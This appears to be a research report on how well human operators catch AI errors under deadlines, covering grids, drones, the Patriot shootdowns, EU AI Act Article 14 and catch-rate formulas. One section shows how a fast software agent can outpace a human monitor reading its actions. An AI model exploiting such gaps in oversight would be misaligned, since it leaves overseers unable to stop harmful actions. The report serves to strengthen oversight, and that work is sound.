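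The researchers tested ACAT, a neural-network tool that displays recommended actions on a large monitor. An expert worked through seven scenarios, each once with ACAT and once without, on different days. The researchers estimated the expert's mental workload from how much the time between heartbeats varied. This variation falls as workload rises.

Workload was higher with ACAT in three scenarios, and some measures suggested the same in a fourth. It was lower with ACAT in one scenario, and results were mixed in another. In the remaining scenario, the participant remembered the solution and finished too quickly to provide enough data. This can happen whenever the same person solves the same problem twice, and a larger study could avoid it by using pairs of different but equally hard scenarios.

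One possible reason for the higher workload is that the operator still had to solve the problem and then compare the solution with ACAT's, a burden Bainbridge described in 1983. But these results can't show whether other operators would find a finished tool more demanding, because they come from one person using an early prototype trained on a single grid with a fixed layout.

Catch rates are harder to measure on a grid than in a gauge-monitoring task, because a grid problem usually has several acceptable solutions and a recommendation can be poor without being clearly wrong. Wenskovitch and colleagues therefore measured how long the participant took, how much the participant changed the grid, and how far equipment remained outside its limits. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would first have to decide how bad a recommendation must be to count as an error.

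The time an operator has to check a proposed action depends on how long that action takes to work. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes. If starting a generator takes 12 minutes and rerouting the power takes 2, the operator has 8 minutes to decide on the generator and 18 to decide on rerouting. An operator who spends 10 minutes checking a recommendation to start the generator can no longer start it in time.

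*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a proposal to keep grid operators from falling out of the loop by having the AI warn them in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions. The warning would have to arrive while operators still had time to decide, and it wouldn't help when the AI was confident but wrong.

### Railways and remote ships

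Mussi and colleagues describe railway scenarios and propose research priorities, but they did not run an experiment with dispatchers. After an accident or technical failure, dispatchers may have to decide within minutes whether to change a train's speed, route or platform. Less urgent changes can take up to a few hours. On a busy network, a local change can delay trains far away.

Railway companies are considering several ways to divide the work of rescheduling trains between people and AI. In one, AI reschedules trains automatically while a supervisor reviews its performance and adjusts its priorities. In another, dispatchers and AI both suggest solutions and check each other's. Checking each proposal could stop a bad decision before it causes delays, but only if the dispatcher has time to check, whereas a supervisor who reviews results afterwards can only prevent the next one.

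CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes AI4REALNET, a project covering power grids, railways and air traffic. The project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and has software that simulates failures and cyberattacks to test the AI. It also has protocols for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience of using the system. If researchers used the simulated failures in sessions with operators, they could count how many bad recommendations the operators caught.

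The maritime evidence concerns people on shore who monitor automated ships. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 articles that mention oversight, including a 2018 study of remote ship monitoring. In that study, experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms. But if ships need fewer crew, fewer people will gain the experience at sea that shore centres depend on. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about the next generation of plant operators.

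### Military tasks with civilian participants

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, tested an adviser for people who supervise six simulated drones. The task was search and rescue, but military operators also supervise several drones while alerts arrive. Most of the 40 participants worked in technology or studied computer science. The first group searched without the adviser, and recordings of their work helped to train it. The second group did two 20-minute searches with the adviser and two without.

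The adviser displayed at most three suggestions at a time, such as dealing with a particular alert or changing how the drones searched. With it, people found 20% more targets (p = 0.04) and scanned 26.2% more of the area (p = 0.002). Both p-values came from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would double them to 0.08 and 0.004, so the evidence is much stronger for the increase in area scanned than for the extra targets.

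Participants usually followed the advice and reported about the same workload with it as without it. They also tended to handle recommended alerts before others. This saves time when the ranking is good, but if the adviser ranks a real survivor low, that person will wait longer.

The experiment by Barr and colleagues contained real AI errors, though they report no deliberately bad advice. The drones' image recognition sometimes mistook other objects for people or missed people, so the operator had to approve each suspected target. The researchers built simulated operators from records of how often real operators accepted true detections and rejected false ones. They judged the adviser by targets found and area scanned. Comparing the acceptance and rejection rates with and without the adviser would show whether people checked detections less carefully when they had advice.

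Participants thought they could manage an average of 7.5 drones with the adviser and 6.8 without it. Barr and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experienced operators struggled to manage three drones in complex settings. The systems differed, but people's confidence is a poor basis for deciding how many drones to assign them.

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) studied a reconnaissance game in which a person flew one aircraft and software flew another. The 60 participants were students and staff at a university. In each four-minute round, the pair tried to identify targets and weapons without taking too much damage. The software followed fixed rules, so the study did not test how people work with a learned system.

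The researchers compared three kinds of preparation. One group read a six-page description of the software, another practised with it, and the third received only basic instructions.

| Preparation | Average score per round | Correct predictions, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the description | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practised with the software | 1,295 | 1.84 |
| Basic instructions only | 1,275 | 1.50 |

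The predictions came from a short quiz about what the software would do in particular situations. None of these differences was statistically significant. Even the prepared groups got more than a third of the answers wrong, although the software was simple and they had just played four rounds with it.

Preparation did change people's behaviour. The software's aircraft was less vulnerable to damage, and both prepared groups were quicker to send it to identify weapons. But many people who had read the description took so little risk themselves that they missed the highest scores. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could use what they had read. A real unit would have to provide those rounds in training.

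More oversight doesn't always help when the person overseeing has another task. Seven participants controlled the software's aircraft so closely that they neglected their own. They often became overwhelmed, and some failed the round.

Two other experiments came closer to testing how people decide whether to take advice. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people recruited through Facebook guided aircraft past enemy fire while an agent recommended routes. The researchers inferred trust from whether people accepted, rejected or ignored each recommendation. People trusted low-ranking, human-like agents more. If an agent's rank and appearance affect how often people accept its routes, a high acceptance rate doesn't show that they judged the routes carefully.

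In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, participants acted as imagery analysts and viewed pictures labelled by a simulated AI. Some had to agree or disagree with the AI before continuing, and the researchers varied the timing in seven ways. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to delegate the decision to AI in future. Such ratings may help explain why commanders delegate decisions, but they don't measure how often people catch the AI's errors. The command game described earlier also measured trust with ratings. A real headquarters also has staff officers, conflicting reports and lives that depend on the decision.

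### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an air-defence system that can engage targets automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft and killed British and American aircrew. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues write in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that US personnel failed to veto the system's automated engagements. Their paper dates the case to 2004.

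The case shows that the effect of a slow check depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. In the earlier example of the controller with 90 seconds, the aircraft turned only if the controller acted on the advice. When a weapon fires unless someone vetoes it, an operator who is still checking at the deadline has in effect approved the shot, even if it is wrong. If the weapon needed approval to fire, the same slow check would delay a correct engagement.

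Cohen and colleagues use the shootdowns as an example of people adopting faulty recommendations. But a crew can fail to veto a recommendation because it trusts the system too much, has too little time, or has no independent information about the aircraft. Training against complacency would help only with the first problem. Anyone citing the shootdowns in a safety argument should take the timing and causes from the official investigations, because a brief summary can't show which of these problems occurred.

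Cohen and colleagues also cite US Airways Flight 1549, whose pilots made little use of the cockpit's decision aids after birds struck both engines. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, saving everyone aboard. The two cases show that human judgement can fail or succeed when time is short, but neither provides a catch rate.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can repeat the reconnaissance game because Bowers and colleagues published its code and data. They usually can't repeat such a study with a real air-defence system because they lack information such as how long crews have to veto an engagement, how often the system misidentifies aircraft, and how crews perform after weeks of false alarms or none at all.

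Secrecy probably also skews which failures become known. In the Patriot case, two governments had to explain the deaths of their own aircrew. A crew that vetoed a wrong engagement might have left no public record, although researchers could learn a great deal from such near misses about how often crews catch errors.

### Security analysts and fast software agents

Analysts in security centres watch computer networks for intrusions and decide which alerts need a response. A language model can summarise an incident or suggest what to do next, but its summary may be convincing even when it omits the most important event. None of the studies described above tested analysts who used a language model during a live incident. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite a research agenda on trust in cybersecurity teams that calls for better insight, context and explanations. It may help researchers choose what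 to study, but a manager can't use it to estimate how many wrong summaries analysts would catch.

Software agents, which carry out tasks themselves, make this problem worse because they can act faster than a person can read. None of the experiments above measured how quickly people notice and stop a misbehaving agent, though security researchers or AI companies may have done so.

Suppose an agent takes two actions per second, and an analyst needs three seconds to read the record of each one. The agent's 60th action, 30 seconds in, is harmful. An analyst who reads every record in order will reach it after three minutes, by which time the agent will have taken another 300 actions. The analyst falls further behind every minute, so concentrating harder won't help much. A summary would be quicker to read, but it would help only if it mentioned the harmful action.

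An analyst who is doing something else will take longer. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving reporting that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. The agent in the example would take 54 actions in that time. Take-over times in the driving meta-analysis were mostly much shorter, but they were measured only up to the driver's first action, which can come before the driver fully understands the situation.

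To deal with this problem, the drone stops and waits for the operator to respond when its image recognition is highly confident that it has found a person. When the recognition is less confident, the drone keeps examining the area and the alert can expire. A software agent could similarly hold its most consequential actions until someone approves them. This would give the operator time to check but slow the work, and people who receive many harmless requests may start approving them without reading. A test of such a design would have to include harmful requests among the harmless ones.

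Cohen and colleagues note that human supervision can make a system perform worse when it has to decide quickly. They also report arguments for keeping people in charge even when this doesn't improve performance, because of legal and ethical requirements and because a crisis may need a solution the algorithm can't produce. These arguments are not evidence that the person can intervene in time.

The table compares the settings. "AI failures" means wrong output from the AI or other automated system, not faults in the plant or grid.

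| Setting | Typical deadline | Participants | Was the AI real? | Did the study test AI failures? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Often minutes | 32 graduate students; licensed crews in a separate study | Working support software, not necessarily learned | None reported | Students made 25% fewer errors with support |
| Chemical plants | Depends on the fault | 47 people in one study and 92, mostly students, in another, with possible overlap | Yes | None reported | Lower perceived workload and better awareness in the study of 47 |
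| Electricity grids | 15 to 30 minutes for emergency limits | One expert | Yes, an early prototype | No planted errors | Workload was higher with AI in at least three of seven scenarios |
| Railways | Minutes in an emergency | No operator experiment in the sources above | Proposed systems | Simulated failures for testing the AI | Scenarios and test protocols |
| Remote ships | Depends on the emergency | Operators with different levels of experience | Automation, not necessarily AI | Alarms, but no reported test of wrong AI advice | Experienced operators did better |
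| Drone supervision | 20-minute searches, with some alerts expiring sooner | 40 people, mostly technology workers and students | Yes | Natural detection errors, but no planted bad advice | 20% more targets found and 26.2% more area scanned |
| Reconnaissance | Four-minute rounds | 60 university students and staff | No, fixed rules | No planted errors | Preparation changed strategy but not average scores |
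| Security centres and fast software agents | Can be shorter than the time needed to read the output | No operator experiment in the sources above | – | – | No measured catch rate or stopping time |

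## What must safety practitioners show, and where does the evidence run out?

Few of the experiments on controllers, clinicians and plant operators measured how often people catch an AI system's errors before a deadline, yet regulators count on people to catch them. Anyone who writes a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to put into service, has to know what the rules require of the human and which parts of the argument have evidence behind them.

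### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has a general rule on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for dispatching emergency services and safety components of the electricity supply, but not systems used only by the military. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that supply these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended to 27 July 2026, lists what those people must be able to do:

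- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias requires only that people be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, which is easier to achieve than getting them to resist it. The Ohio State researchers suspected that misleading predictions change how nurses read a patient's data. If so, a nurse could understand automation bias well and still be misled.

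Article 14 also sets no time limit and no minimum catch rate. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it does require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

Time-critical systems often cannot be stopped in a safe state. A chemical plant may have a safe shutdown, but when someone switches off a digital air traffic controller, its aircraft are still flying and the human controller has to take them over at once. A safety case for such a system needs to cover the minutes after someone switches it off.

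### When the duties start, and what they leave out

None of these duties applies yet. The first were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The EU attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

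Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a model is on the market before the relevant date, its provider can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public ambulance service could therefore still be using dispatch software in 2029 that nobody has had to assess under Article 14. For learned systems, the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

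The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only for user assistance or convenience has no safety function, and a provider might well describe an AI adviser that way. But a component is also a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, however the provider describes it.

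Training duties also became less strict. Organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Rules for aviation, medicine and nuclear power

In civil aviation, the high-risk requirements take effect indirectly. The European Union requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also classifies AI applications by level, which Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues set out as follows:

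| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Augments the human's abilities |
| 1B | Helps the human make decisions and select actions |
| 2A | Cooperates with the human |
| 2B | Collaborates with the human |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the human can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and the human cannot override it |

An adviser that proposes a heading would presumably be level 1B. Level 3B might cover a system that keeps an aircraft safe after human oversight is lost.

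The levels describe who has authority, but that person may not have time to use it. Suppose a level 3A system acts five seconds after announcing its decision, and a controller needs eight seconds to read the announcement. The controller is allowed to override the system but can't do so in time, so in practice the system works like level 3B.

Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues also summarise research on what an AI system should tell its user: what it intends to do, why, and how likely it is to succeed. In two experiments, giving people progressively more of this information did not necessarily lead to better outcomes. A list of what the screen displays is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight.

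In medicine, for example, if EU device law requires an independent body to assess an AI system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, the AI Act's high-risk duties will generally apply alongside that law from August 2028. However, the Commission can limit specific duties, including human oversight, where device law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A manufacturer planning an oversight study in 2026 therefore can't yet know exactly which requirements the study must meet.

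The NRC's 2007 fire guidance, with its timed demonstrations, comes closest to a test against the clock. A successful demonstration shows that people can reach and close a valve before the deadline. But because the crew already knows what to do, it doesn't show that they would notice if software had told them to close the wrong valve.

Technical standards usually supply the detail that laws leave out. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. In *Human factors in the age of AI*, Vatn and Myklebust (2026) describe the standards on human factors, safety and AI as limited and call this an "unresolved standardization gap". They expect the next edition of IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related control systems, to refer more clearly to AI but leave human factors largely implicit.

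Vatn and Myklebust suggest using ANSI/HFES 400, an American standard for assessing how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. An assessment could reveal that nobody has tested the system with real users, but a practitioner couldn't tell from a high rating how many errors its users catch.

Good standards also don't guarantee good practice. According to Johnsen and Park, Norway's petroleum regulator had long published guidelines on alarms, yet when it audited alarm systems in 2021–2022, it made critical remarks about all but one of the installations.

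### Turning the assumption into a claim that can fail

These rules all assume that a competent person can notice a wrong output and correct it in time. Saghafian and colleagues write that an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand the system and the power to intervene. Article 14 covers both requirements. In time-critical work the overseer also needs enough time, which only the nuclear guidance makes explicit.

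The claim that "a human remains in control" is hard to test. A more useful claim would be one that a simulator study could disprove. For example, it could state that trained operators, at normal staffing levels, correct at least 90% of the system's wrong outputs within 60 seconds and wrongly reject no more than 2% of its correct ones.

The numbers in such a claim can be combined into an estimate of how often the operator and AI together get a case wrong:

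$$\text{joint error} = p(1-d) + (1-p)f$$

Here $p$ is the AI's error rate, $d$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the rate at which the operator rejects correct advice. The first term covers wrong outputs that the operator accepts, and the second covers correct outputs that the operator replaces with something worse. The formula assumes that the operator fully corrects every caught error and that rejecting correct advice always leads to an error.

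Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the operator catches 60% of its errors and rejects 4% of its correct advice:

$$0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.04 = 0.020 + 0.038 = 0.058$$

The AI alone would be wrong in 5% of cases, so adding the operator makes the result slightly worse. If the operator instead catches 90% of the AI's errors and rejects only 2% of its correct advice, the joint error rate falls to 0.005 + 0.019 = 0.024, or 2.4%, less than half the AI's own rate.

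The operator improves on the AI only if joint error is below $p$, which simplifies to:

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. As the AI improves, each error the operator catches has to make up for more opportunities to reject good advice. For an operator who catches 90% of errors, the limits are:

| AI's error rate | Correct outputs per error | Highest $f$ at which the operator still helps |
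|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.09% |

Even a good AI system may still need supervision, because the formula counts every error equally, and letting a wrong heading through may be far more dangerous than replacing an efficient heading with a slower, safe one. In the first example, if an uncaught AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly rejected recommendation, the total harm with the operator is 10 × 0.020 + 0.038 = 0.238, compared with 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the AI alone. The operator raises the error rate but more than halves the harm. A safety case should therefore report uncaught AI errors and wrongly rejected recommendations separately before adding them.

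Practitioners also need to check the assumption about full correction. An operator might notice 90% of wrong headings but find a safe alternative in time for only two thirds of those. The value of $d$ in the formula is then 0.6, not 0.9.

### Which values published studies supply

The AI's error rate is the easiest of the three to get, because developers can run the system on cases with known answers. The rate still depends on what they count. The Copenhagen dispatch software missed 15% of cardiac arrests, but 82% of its alerts were false. A practitioner needs the current model version's error rate for the output the operator will judge, measured on cases like those where the system will be used. A deadline can also change $p$, because earlier advice may be based on less information.

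Catch rates are much harder to find. Earlier sections supply a few values, but none that a practitioner could transfer to a control room:

| Task | Participants | Deadline | Catch rate | Main obstacle to using it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting students' results | Lay people | 10 s | 48% | Planted errors were easy to spot |
| Predicting students' results | Lay people | 25 s | 67% | Planted errors were easy to spot |
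| Trauma decisions | Trained providers | Up to about 2 min | 51% | Most kept an answer they had chosen before the advice |
| Sepsis doses | Physicians | None | 83% | The wrong doses were extreme |

Fitting a line to these figures would not give a reliable estimate of the catch rate at 60 seconds, because the tasks, people and errors all differ. For the same reason, the rise from 48% to 83% is weak evidence about the effect of time. Only the student-results task varied the deadline while keeping the task the same, and its participants were lay people. None of the studies of professionals described in this report measured how the catch rate changes with the deadline.

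Catch rates may also depend on the AI's error rate. Saghafian and colleagues describe the "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes people less vigilant. Suppose an update cuts $p$ from 5% to 2%, but operators relax and their catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. Uncaught errors then rise from 5 to 8 per 1,000 cases. A catch rate measured before a major update may therefore be too high for the new version.

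Researchers are even less consistent in reporting how often people reject correct advice. The sepsis physicians stopped 29% of safe recommendations, but a practitioner can't use this figure as $f$. Stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily an error, so the formula's second assumption fails.

The trauma experiment comes closer to supplying both rates. By a rough count, participants saw about 203 correct recommendations before moving on and still gave the wrong answer in at least 51 of those decisions, so $f$ was about 25% or more. They also failed to correct 35 of the 71 wrong recommendations. That makes at least 86 errors in about 274 decisions, compared with 71 if they had always followed the AI. But the AI was simulated and the cases were deliberately borderline, so the result doesn't show that trauma teams should always follow a real one.

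The existing guidance on how long operators need isn't much firmer. Johnsen and Park base their estimate of 10 minutes partly on EEMUA 191, an alarm standard that they read as allowing six high-priority alarms an hour. A limit on alarms per hour is a poor measure of how long one alarm takes, because operators also have other work. Johnsen and Park treat 2 minutes as an exceptional minimum, based on how long the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 took to decide what to do.

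European controllers, however, typically gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after a conflict alert, so well-practised responses to a familiar problem can be much faster than 2 minutes. Working out that a plausible recommendation is wrong may be closer to the unexpected situations that Johnsen and Park have in mind, so practitioners can't assume it will take only 10 seconds.

### Filling the gaps with human reliability analysis

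Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare or dangerous to observe. They use human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. The analyst breaks the task into steps, looks for ways each could fail, and estimates the probability of each failure from plant records, simulator sessions, data from other industries and expert judgement.

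The NRC's IDHEAS method, which adds the probability of running out of time ($P_t$) to the probability of failing for any other reason ($P_c$), fits the oversight problem well. If "failure" means not correcting a wrong AI output, then:

$$d = 1 - (P_t + P_c)$$

Suppose 30% of operators could not finish a check before the deadline, and another 7% would have time but still accept the wrong advice. The catch rate is then 63%. Separating the two kinds of failure shows where to spend money. Training people to recognise bad advice could raise the catch rate by at most 7 percentage points, while an earlier warning or a shorter check could raise it by up to 30.

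Practitioners can estimate $P_t$ fairly well by timing trained operators as they read and check realistic outputs. $P_c$ is harder to estimate. Human reliability analysts commonly start with a base failure rate for a similar task and multiply it by factors for conditions such as stress, poor displays or inexperience.

For example, an analyst might start with a 1% chance that a trained crew misdiagnoses a fault and multiply it by 10 because the situation is unfamiliar and stressful, giving a failure rate of 10%. A colleague might argue that a fluent but wrong recommendation is like a misleading instrument and multiply by another 5, giving 50%. If everyone has enough time, the first estimate implies $d$ = 0.9 and the second $d$ = 0.5. With $p$ = 0.05 and $f$ = 0.04, the first analyst would get a joint error of 0.043 and conclude that the operator improves on the AI, while the second would get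 0.063 and conclude that the operator makes things worse. No experiment described here would settle which factor is right.

The argument for using these methods anyway is that organisations have to decide before the ideal studies exist. A safety case that gives no catch rate usually still relies on one, which may be an unstated assumption that operators catch everything. Writing down a figure lets colleagues challenge it. Analysts can also use these methods to compare two designs, even if neither absolute figure is reliable.

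It also makes analysts consider whether safeguards fail together. Suppose two people each miss 10% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of wrong outputs. If the second person reads the same persuasive AI summary and misses half of the errors that the first missed, both will miss 5%. A second reviewer could therefore help much less than the 1% figure suggests, unless that reviewer checks separate information.

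The main objection to using the older data is that they describe different failures. An operator who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis may have understood the screen perfectly, unlike a crew that misreads a correct pressure gauge. Multiplying a base rate for misreading instruments doesn't necessarily produce a rate for accepting wrong diagnoses. A manager who sees only "90%" may also mistake the calculated figure for a measurement.

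These objections rule out using a single judged value of $P_c$ as proof that oversight works, but they are weaker when the analyst gives a range. If the system is acceptable even at the lowest plausible catch rate, the missing data may not matter much. If it is acceptable only at 90%, as in the example above, the safety case depends on a number that nobody has measured. The organisation then has to measure it, give operators more time, or find a safeguard that doesn't depend on them.

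## Which questions should a safety programme answer first, and how?

If a safety case depends on how often people catch an AI's errors, and nobody has measured this, the organisation must decide which studies to fund first. Researchers have published several lists of research questions about people and AI, but these are meant to guide whole fields. A practitioner needs a shorter list of questions whose answers could change a decision about a particular system.

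### Four published agendas

The longest list comes from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which focuses mainly on military operations. It sets out 57 research objectives, grouped into goals for the next 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15 years. Its committee said it couldn't fully prioritise them because all were important. One objective is to develop ways to test people and AI together at or beyond the limits of what the AI can do. Another includes studying how time pressure affects decisions made with different kinds of AI.

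Wong, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy*, describe a workshop at which 23 human-factors scientists, computer scientists and sailors chose five priorities for the Navy. The near-term priorities were measures of how well people and AI perform together, and testbeds (simulated tasks that researchers can reuse). The next priority was working out how to divide tasks between people and AI. The long-term priorities were AI that keeps track of its human teammates, and development teams that combine several disciplines.

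Warner, Stucky and colleagues propose a research agenda for anaesthesia in *The Cognitive Transaction* (2026). They argue that researchers have studied how accurate AI models are and how hospitals adopt them, but have largely neglected the seconds in which a clinician decides what to do with an output during an operation. A clinician can verify a monitor reading of 88% blood oxygen and knows how to respond, but nobody can verify a predicted risk of 0.73 at that moment, because it concerns something that may never happen. They want research on why clinicians and AI disagree, how reliance changes over many cases, what form of output a busy clinician can use, and how to study clinicians' reasoning in realistic conditions.

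The fourth agenda comes from 20 people working on digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports in the European JARVIS project. They wrote down their concerns at a workshop, and Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues sorted 103 statements into 13 topics. Designing the system around its user came up most often (15 mentions), followed by trust (11) and the exchange of information between person and AI (10). These counts are only a rough guide to importance, because the session lasted 25 minutes and the group that listed the most challenges won a badge.

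All four agendas call for better ways to study or measure how people and AI perform together. They differ on how soon different disciplines can work together. The Navy workshop treated multidisciplinary development teams as a distant goal, partly because they would require organisational changes, while Warner and colleagues think clinicians and psychologists can start designing simulator studies together now. These views are compatible, since a few researchers can collaborate on a study long before a navy changes how it develops software.

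### What developers ask that researchers do not

The JARVIS developers asked what should happen when the AI is wrong or stops working, and who is then responsible. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues compared the workshop's topics with the Academies' list and found that the Academies' committee had focused more on detecting bias and making AI aware of its own limits. The developers' questions are more urgent for a time-critical system because it often has no safe way to stop.

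Developers also wanted to know what data about operators they may record, store and use. The Academies' committee discussed this only occasionally, perhaps because it took a more scientific approach. But the answer affects what safety researchers can measure, since operator data includes eye movements, keystrokes and records of rejected advice. An organisation that settles its data rules late may be unable to use the records it needs.

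Some developers doubted that they wanted an AI teammate. One asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" They regarded their current products as clever tools, and nobody mentioned team processes, which the Academies' committee considered important. So practitioners can probably start with whether a person can catch a tool's mistakes, and leave most questions about teamwork until later.

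### Seven questions, ranked by the decisions they affect

None of the three shorter agendas specifically includes the catch rate at a given deadline, although a safety case may depend on it. The ranking below therefore starts with the decisions a practitioner has to make.

| Question | What to measure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How long does checking take? | Time to a completed check, including for slow operators | Whether to count human review as a safeguard |
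| 2. How many errors do operators catch by the deadline? | Catch rate, and how often operators reject correct advice | Whether to put the system into service |
| 3. How well do people take over after long monitoring? | Time to the first correct action, and errors in the minutes after it | How much work to let the AI handle |
| 4. What changes over months of use? | Catch rates of new and long-term users | How often to retrain and retest operators |
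| 5. What does a model update change? | Catch rate for errors that only the new version makes | Whether to repeat the operator study |
| 6. How many systems can one person supervise? | Catch rate as the number of systems rises | How many operators to employ |
| 7. Do results from students and simulators hold at work? | Differences between groups facing the same error | Which cheaper evidence to accept |

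Checking time comes first because the catch rate hardly matters if most operators can't finish a check before the deadline. The best evidence is a few isolated figures, such as the extra 77 seconds that pathologists took to interpret and verify one AI tool's output. Researchers can measure checking time by timing how long trained operators in a simulator take to compare each realistic AI output with independent information and reach a verdict. Operators' own estimates aren't a reliable substitute. AI Frontiers cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

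The best evidence on the catch rate among professionals comes from intensive-care physicians, who stopped 83% of unsafe doses but had no deadline. A better study would randomly assign operators to different deadlines and give each one wrong output after a long run of correct ones. Another group would face the same situation without AI. If 30% of that group also chose the wrong action, the AI's advice would not account for every mistake in the other groups.

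Studies of how well people take over from automation cover either very short or very long periods of use. Ten minutes of automation did no measurable harm in a 1992 experiment, while experienced doctors found fewer growths in unassisted colonoscopies after three months of regular AI use, though the AI may not have been the cause. Neither result covers a normal shift. Researchers could have operators supervise the AI for two hours, switch it off at a busy moment, and compare their performance with that of operators who had worked by hand throughout. They would need to keep measuring after the first response, because someone can act quickly and still misunderstand the situation. If operators can safely take over only 35 flights, for example, the organisation has a reason not to let an operator and the AI handle 50 together.

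Evidence on the effects of months of use is even weaker. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports a concern from David Bates of Harvard University that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves, but this is an expert's prediction and not a measurement. Warner and colleagues suggest recording how much clinicians rely on the AI as they make each decision, across many cases, and comparing this with the outcomes. To measure how often operators catch AI errors, researchers could test different operators after one, six and twelve months of use, so that the AI's error still surprises each person.

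The best evidence on updates comes from the CAJA experiments, in which a more accurate AI could lower the joint performance of person and AI. Developers can start with little effort by running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and listing the errors that only the new version makes. If these errors are of a new kind, operators need to face some of them in a simulator before the update goes live. The Academies' committee also recommends a process for tracking software changes and their unintended effects on people's work. A manager could use this process to identify updates that need an operator study, but it can't replace the study.

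In one study of supervising several systems, people thought they could manage an average of 7.5 drones with an AI adviser, but this was only their opinion. Research on human-agent teams usually starts with small teams. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) reports that 58 of the testbeds in one analysis (56.3%) paired one person with one agent, while only 8 (7.8%) had multiple people and multiple agents.

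Suppose each drone sends a request for a decision every four minutes on average, and each check takes 45 seconds. Six drones would need 270 seconds of checking every 240 seconds, so one operator can keep up with at most five. Four drones would keep the operator busy 75% of the time. If requests come at random, about three quarters of them will arrive while the operator is dealing with another one. With a deadline of 60 seconds, a request that waits more than 15 seconds can't be fully checked in time. A study should therefore add drones until the catch rate falls, and include requests that arrive together.

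The question about students and simulators affects how much we can rely on every other result. It comes last because researchers first need results to compare. *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (Wong, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing students, Navy civilians who know the work, and active-duty sailors almost in parallel. Researchers can try many designs quickly with students and use the other groups to check whether the promising ones still work.

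The Navy team also plans scenarios at different levels of secrecy, such as disaster relief for unclassified studies and real training exercises for classified ones. This is practical, but if students do one scenario and sailors another, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the people or the tasks, so all three groups need at least one scenario in common.

Results from controlled tests may not hold at work, even when the participants are professionals. The Academies' committee cites an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers found only in the field. Researchers can look for such problems by comparing measures available in both settings, such as response times and how often people follow the AI's advice.

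### How many operators a study needs

Suppose every operator in a study meets one unexpected wrong output and catches it. Operators in general may still miss some. If the true miss rate is $m$, the probability that all $n$ operators catch the error is:

$$(1-m)^n$$

With 95% confidence, the study rules out any miss rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest miss rate still possible is:

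$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

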